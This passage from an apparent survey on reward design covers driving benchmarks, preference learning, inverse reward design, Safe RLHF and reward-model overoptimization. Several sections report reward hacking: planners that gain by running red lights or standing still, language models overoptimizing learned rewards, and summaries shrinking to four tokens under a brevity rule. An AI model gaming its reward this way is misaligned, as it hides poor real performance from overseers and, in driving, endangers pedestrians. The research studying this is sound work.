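It seems reasonable for passengers to control what mainly affects them, such as how smooth the ride is, how much energy it uses and whether it can take a few minutes longer. They should not control the weights on collisions, red lights or distance from pedestrians, because other people bear much of that risk. A regulator should set those weights, or at least a manufacturer that has to answer to one. The regulator could limit the measured crash rate and require the car to stay within that limit at every setting a passenger can choose. A minimum collision weight would not be enough, because passengers could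 change its effect by adjusting other weights.

A policy with adjustable weights also keeps the reckless driving styles it learned in training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that lowering one input made their car more likely to run red lights. Anyone with access to that input could make the car drive dangerously. A manufacturer could reduce this danger by training the version it sells only on acceptable safety weights and keeping the reckless drivers in the simulated traffic.

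### Benchmark scores that multiply

The benchmarks that rank driving models also have to reduce a trip to one number, and developers increasingly train on these scores as well. The nuPlan score for a scene multiplies a set of checks by a weighted average:

$$\text{score} = \prod_m \text{check}_m \times \frac{5\,\text{progress} + 5\,\text{time to collision} + 4\,\text{speed limit} + 2\,\text{comfort}}{16}$$

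The checks cover at-fault collisions, leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction and failing to make progress. NAVSIM's score has the same form. Its original version multiplies checks for at-fault collisions and leaving the road by an average of progress, time to collision and comfort, weighted 5:5:2. The second version, which Girgis and colleagues used, adds checks, including one for driving direction.

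Because the checks are multiplied into the score, failing any one of them makes the total zero. If a car causes a serious collision, the scene scores zero however fast and smooth the ride was. But the score doesn't rank these failures by severity, so hitting a pedestrian scores no worse than driving onto an empty verge. Once a car is certain to fail one check, the score provides no incentive to avoid failing another.

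The veto also applies only within a scene, and a benchmark averages over many scenes. Suppose one planner never crashes and scores 92 in every scene, while another scores 0 when it crashes and 93 otherwise. The second planner ranks higher as long as it crashes in fewer than 1 scene in 93. At 15 seconds per scene, it could crash about once every 23 minutes and still rank higher.

A model can also gain from whatever the score leaves out. The nuPlan score ignores red lights, rewards progress and penalises hard braking, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that running a red light can be an advantage. When the CaRL researchers trained for this benchmark, they dropped their penalties for red lights and stop signs because the score doesn't count these violations and because the recorded human drivers often appeared to commit them, partly because of labelling errors.

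*CaRL* also trained a version whose reward adds progress, time to collision, speed and comfort in the same proportions as the nuPlan score, and gave it twice as much data. Its score rose from 91.3 to 93.9 in recorded traffic that doesn't react to the car. In preliminary tests in CARLA, however, the same reward led to worse driving, because a stationary car earns full points for everything except progress. In nuPlan, each scene starts with the car already moving at a human driver's speed, so an agent is less likely to learn to stand still. *CaRL* recommends this reward only to developers who want the highest nuPlan score.

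PDM-Closed is tailored even more directly to the benchmark, because it generates 15 paths along the lane and picks the best one by a measure similar to the nuPlan score. This was enough to beat the original CaRL, even though PDM-Closed can't change lanes.

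## Can the components be learned from people's judgements?

Engineers wrote nearly all of the rewards described so far by hand, including the benchmark scores. They could instead fit a reward to recordings of how people drive, or to people's judgements of which of two drives is better. This suits components that people recognise easily but struggle to put into a formula, such as a considerate merge.

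### Fitting a reward to what people do or prefer

Researchers call the first approach inverse reinforcement learning. The designer chooses features of a trip, such as its length in minutes and the number of hard brakings, and lists them in a vector $\phi(\xi)$ for each trajectory $\xi$. A common version from 2008 assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the better trajectory:

$$P(\xi) \propto \exp\big(w^\top \phi(\xi)\big)$$

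The algorithm searches for the weights $w$ that make the recorded trips most likely. In the hypothetical commute used earlier to compare weights, the brisk style was four minutes faster than the gentle one but included one hard braking. If a driver chooses the brisk style on three trips out of four, and the penalty for each minute is 1 point, the best-fitting penalty for a hard braking is about 2.9 points, because $e^{4-2.9}$ is about 3, the ratio of brisk to gentle trips. These trips can't be used to estimate the penalty for a collision, since neither style risked one.

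With comparisons, people only have to recognise good driving, not produce it. Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the chance that someone prefers $A$ to $B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

If trip $A$ scores 2 points more than trip $B$, the model predicts that 88% of people will prefer $A$. Training adjusts a network's scores until they fit the recorded choices. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every trip doesn't change them, and a score of zero has no meaning of its own.

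### What is left for the designer

The designer still has to choose what the reward can depend on. A learned reward that omits passengers' comfort has the same problem as a hand-written one, because no weighting of the other attributes reliably protects comfort. A neural network can find its own features in raw data, but it can learn only from what the raters noticed, and the videos in the Reasonable Crowd study showed little about comfort.

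The wording of the question also matters. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), annotators pick the more "ethically appropriate" of two simulated drives, which may not be the safer or more pleasant one. The choice of pairs matters too. When people compared a human driver's path with an alternative for *DriveCritic* (2025), they chose the human's path in 91.7% of pairs that traded lane position against progress, but in only 60.4% of pairs that differed in progress alone. A designer who collected only the first kind of pair might conclude that copying human drivers is nearly always right.

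In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), raters also give reasons for each choice between drives, and a network learns to predict both the choices and the reasons. The reasons make the reward easier to interpret, but the network still gives each step a single score.

Some systems described as learning from preferences use no human judgements. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) sorts possible paths into better and worse with an automatic scorer, which has four adjustable weights and two cutoffs chosen by experiment, so the preferences come from a hand-made weighted sum. A language model supplies the preferences in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026). *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) keeps a person involved. A language model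 writes several reward functions for the racing game, another model compares the agents trained on them, and a person comments on the best one.

### Reading a written reward as evidence

Designers who write a reward by hand usually have particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in those situations, rather than as a definition that applies everywhere.

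Their method assumes that a designer with true weights $w$ is more likely to write a reward $\tilde w$ if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ lists the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in the training environment, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible set of true weights. Suppose the training map contains grass and dirt but no lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour, so the robot remains uncertain about lava even if the designer gave it a weight of zero.

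The robot then plans for the worst case among several rewards sampled from these probabilities. Suppose a car's designer considered only dry roads, and the car reaches a flooded street that would save travel time worth 3 points. Three sampled rewards assign 10, 0 and −10 points to driving through water. Their average is 0, so a car that planned with the average would drive in to save time. In the worst case the shortcut is worth 3 − 10 = −7 points, so a car that plans for the worst case takes the longer route.

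Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small grid maps. In the simple versions, the robot reliably avoided lava that its written reward left out. It also did well when it had 50 raw measurements per square instead of a lava detector. All methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mislabel lava as the target.

Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that would be good. The designer must also choose a reference point, because a plan's worst case means little without something to compare it with. If the reference is staying at the start, a very uncertain robot stays there, so a very uncertain car would never leave the car park. The researchers got better results by comparing each plan with typical behaviour from training. They did not test the method with human designers, and it can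 find the true reward only if that reward is close to one of those it considers.

### A separate reward for each situation

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) did involve people in their study, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. Designers wrote a different reward for each training environment, and the method then inferred one common reward. This splits the work by situation, whereas separate values and constraints split the objective by component.

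Suppose that on a motorway, any price for hard braking between 1 and 5 minutes gives the driving a designer wants, while outside a school the price has to be between 3 and 10. A designer who tunes one reward for both has to find the range from 3 to 5. One who tunes them separately might stop at 2 for the motorway and 8 for the school. The algorithm treats each reward as evidence about the behaviour it produces, so it can still infer that the common price is probably between 3 and 5. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the common reward and $\tilde\theta_i$ for the one written in environment $M_i$,

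$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta_1, \ldots, \tilde\theta_N) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, M_i)$$

The robot plans with the average of this distribution, so it ends up with an ordinary scalar reward.

Thirty people tried both separate and joint design on five grid maps, and 60 others tried both on a simulated robot arm that had to keep a suitable distance from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. They set the weights with sliders. Across the two studies, separate design took 51.4% less time on average, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. The resulting rewards also had 69.8% less regret (the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour) in new environments. Separate design still did better when the researchers applied the same kind of inference to the jointly designed rewards, so the inference method alone does not explain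 the gain.

Follow-up studies on grid maps found a smaller advantage for separate design, which took 25.7% less time and produced 43.6% less regret. It helped most when each map contained three or four of the five types of terrain. When every map contained all five, designing for one map was as hard as designing for all of them, and the two methods did about equally well. Separate design saved a significant amount of time with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

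Participants had an easier job than real designers because the researchers showed them the path the robot should take. Ratner and colleagues suggest the method for self-driving cars, where no single test drive contains every kind of weather, traffic and road. The method should help with tradeoffs that come up often in at least one environment, but it can't determine how heavily to penalize a collision if no environment involves a tradeoff between collision risk and something else.

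### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Researchers have tested separately learned components most thoroughly in language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) splits this process into two parts because a complete answer to a dangerous question can be both helpful and harmful.

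1. Raters check each answer against 14 categories of harm and label it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them.
2. They compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. A reward model $R$ learns from the helpfulness choices, and a cost model $C$ learns from the harmlessness choices and the safety labels.
4. The language model trains to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost within a limit. A multiplier, adjusted as in the Lagrangian method for cars, sets the price of harm.

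The third step has to give the cost a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone can't provide. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful answer and $y_l$ the less harmful, the cost model minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry curve and $s$ is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for a safe one. The first term puts the two answers in the right order. The others push harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it, so that a limit on cost refers to something the raters judged.

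Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a harm score below zero but settled for a limit on the average score, which is easier to train. A model can meet this limit while still giving a few very harmful answers, just as a car can meet a limit on average risk while still making a few very dangerous trips.

They applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model of the time, adding prompts that had provoked harmful answers before the second and third rounds. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human raters also found the answers more helpful. The model's Elo scores rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which corresponds to beating the original model in about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

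Raters were more consistent when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% on a single overall preference. In spot checks, researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgements and fewer than 80% of the overall ones. A model trained on the overall preferences became more helpful but improved much less on harmlessness. That model was also trained without a limit on cost, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the labels.

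The study also compared the moving multiplier with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and the middle weights of 1 and 2 gave worse results than the multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. This is better evidence that adjusting a weight during training can help than many of the driving comparisons provide, because they tried only one or two sets of weights.

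### What followed Safe RLHF

By 2026 separate reward and cost models had become a standard starting point, and researchers were mostly changing how the limit was enforced. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the design to questions about images. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticises the original design for not formally guaranteeing that the trained model meets its limit, and replaces the limit on average cost with one that should hold with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty instead of a multiplier that changes during training.

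The multiplier can also keep swinging during training, as it can for driving agents. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this instability for several objectives, each with its own minimum standard. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text. A developer can then change the balance without retraining, as with GigaFlow's adjustable driving weights.

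### How far can a learned score be pushed?

A reward model only estimates people's judgements, and training against it favours answers that score well, including those it scores too highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a fixed "gold-standard" model in place of human raters. They trained a second model on its labels and found that optimising the second model's score too far could make answers worse by the gold standard.

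In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the reward combines several such scores. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a real reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other measures of text quality in place of human ratings.

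When the model trained on either score alone, quality rose at first and then fell. Moskovitz and colleagues call the turning point the proxy point. With both scores in play, the best combination was not the same as the two separate proxy points, which they attribute to the scores being correlated. A made-up formula shows how this can happen. Let quality depend on two scores, $a$ and $b$, that partly measure the same thing:

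$$q = 4a + 4b - a^2 - b^2 - ab$$

If $b$ stays at 0, quality peaks at 4 when $a = 2$, and the same holds for $b$ when $a$ stays at 0. Raising both to 2 also gives a quality of 4, so raising the second score adds nothing. Quality is highest, at about 5.3, when $a = b = 4/3$. In a car, distance from other vehicles and time to collision could overlap like this. Targets that are sensible separately might together produce a driver who hangs back too far.

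Moskovitz and colleagues train each score up to its proxy point and no further. The main reward becomes staying close to the original model, and each score gets its own multiplier. Requiring each score to equal its target, rather than setting the target as a minimum, prevents the score from rising past it while the model improves a related score. They report that the constraints improved quality, but finding the proxy points takes either several training runs or repeated quality checks during one run. The method therefore needs a trustworthy measure of quality, which the learned scores were supposed to replace. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the idea to learned reward models, but only one at a time.

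Developers can also average several reward models, although *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) notes that this doesn't remove errors the models share. The paper's method instead uses the estimated probability that people would prefer an answer to a reference answer as the reward. Since a probability can't exceed 1, an answer gains little from an extremely high score.

### When one objective improves and another gets worse

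Even accurate scores can interfere with each other. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, a study first released in February 2026, compared nine ways of training language models on several objectives. Five combine the rewards, including a plain weighted sum and the Lagrangian method, and four combine the changes that each objective would make to the network. None ranks the objectives. These are results for small models trained on an equally weighted sum:

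| Task | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Clarity, from 0.03 to 0.99 | Accuracy, from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36 |
| Following instructions | Instructions followed, up 0.19 | Helpfulness, down 0.04 |
| Writing code | Length, from 73 tokens to 19 | Programs passing their tests, from 57% to 42% |
| Summarising | Faithfulness, from 0.16 to 0.79 | Coverage, from 0.24 to 0.05 |

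In mathematics, they trained three models with each of the nine methods and with their own remedy. Nineteen of the 30 runs showed interference, and accuracy was the objective that suffered in all 19. A model trained on accuracy alone finished at 0.54, so most of the loss came from the other objectives. The choice of model mattered more than the method. Eighteen of the 19 cases came from two models in the same family, and the other came from a newer model trained with the weighted sum.

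Lu and Jiang explain the effect with a covariance, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. If $s$ is the combined score and $\eta$ the size of a small training step, objective $m$ changes by about

$$\Delta r_m \approx \eta\, \mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s)$$

Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are short, clear and wrong, while the other half are long, muddled and right. An answer earns 1 point each for accuracy, clarity and brevity. With equal weights, a short answer scores 2 and a long one scores 1, so accuracy has a negative covariance with the total. Training therefore favours short answers, and accuracy falls. Accuracy would need more than twice the weight of each of the others to reverse this. The covariance law describes only one small training step, and it did not predict some of the declines. Accuracy in mathematics and coverage in summaries both fell even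 though their covariance with the total was almost never negative.

The proposed remedy, COVER, raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance falls below a target. In mathematics, its most effective setting raised final accuracy from 0.36 to 0.44 but lowered the brevity score from 0.96 to 0.86. By the end, accuracy had 74% of the total weight. The target was so high that the algorithm never reached it and raised the weight at every step, so whoever set the target had in effect decided that accuracy came first. COVER also reduced the decline in working code, again with a loss of brevity. It did not prevent the summaries from losing nearly half their coverage in the first ten steps, before the weights had changed much. With a larger model, only a low target worked reliably.

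Simple rules, rather than people's judgements, produced nearly all the scores in this study, and the "helpfulness" score was a word count capped at 120 or 150. This rules out rater error as the cause. One rule probably made the problem worse. An answer earned the point for brevity if it was shorter than the average answer so far in training, so the limit fell as answers got shorter. The summaries ended up about four tokens long. A car rewarded for driving faster than its own past average would have the same incentive to keep speeding up.

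### Easier to audit, but still someone's priorities

With separate models, an auditor can test the harm model on answers that people have already labelled, and developers can replace it without changing the others. In Dai and colleagues' final test, the cost model misjudged whether an answer was safe about one time in seven. With a single reward model, that error could go unnoticed, since a low score might mean that the answer was harmful or only unhelpful. Song (2026) also warns in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* that coarse, single-score labels make reward hacking more likely.

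Asking raters separate questions doesn't resolve their real disagreements, though. Dai and colleagues' raters still disagreed on about three pairs in ten. Song reports that agreement is often too low on complex reasoning and coding tasks, which limits what a model can learn from the labels. Replacing people with a language model introduces other biases, such as a preference for longer answers, the first answer shown, or answers from its own model family.

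Someone also has to decide how the components combine. Dai and colleagues chose the 14 categories of harm and the limit on average cost themselves, rather than learning them from the raters' comparisons. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a combining rule meant to represent everyone may reflect only average preferences and neglect minorities. The people affected could instead vote between several trained policies, but this is slow and has the usual problems of voting. Even PRISM, a set of ratings from an unusually varied group, is entirely in English and comes from online workers.

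The balance itself can be learned, but it depends on what the training rewards. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model agents that must choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule. With fixed weights, a valuable enough task outweighs the rule, even where people never reward breaking it. An agent that learns from experience converges on the tradeoffs its environment rewards, good or bad, and later training that rewards only the task can undo what it learned. A hard prohibition avoids this but can't adapt if the rule is mistaken.

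### From harmful text to dangerous driving

Asking separate questions should help with driving too. People can probably agree more easily on which of two rides was smoother, or which car was more considerate to a cyclist, than on which drive was better overall. The results on overlapping scores and interference should also apply to driving, since they don't depend on the scores being about text. The NAVSIM experiment showed a similar pattern, since models trained on weighted sums made more progress but left the road more often.

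Learning about harm will be much harder. More than half of Alpaca's answers to the test prompts were harmful, so raters had plenty of examples. But if a car crashes on one trip in 100,000, a set of 10,000 pairs of trips has only an 18% chance of containing any crashes. Developers can stage dangerous scenes in a simulator, much as Dai and colleagues collected prompts that provoked harmful answers. They eventually reduced the share of harmful answers to 2.45%, which was a large improvement for a chatbot, but a car with that rate would cause harm about once every 41 trips.

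Raters also can't tell from a video how likely a collision was. Suppose a car passes a parked van at 50 km/h in one clip and 30 km/h in another, and no child runs out in either. People may prefer the slower car, but they can't tell whether the faster one had a one-in-ten-thousand or a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. A simulator can estimate that chance by running the scene many times with a child behind the van, if its designers know how often children run out. It is therefore better to measure collision risk than to learn it from opinions, and to ask raters about comfort and consideration, where their reactions are what the designer wants to know.
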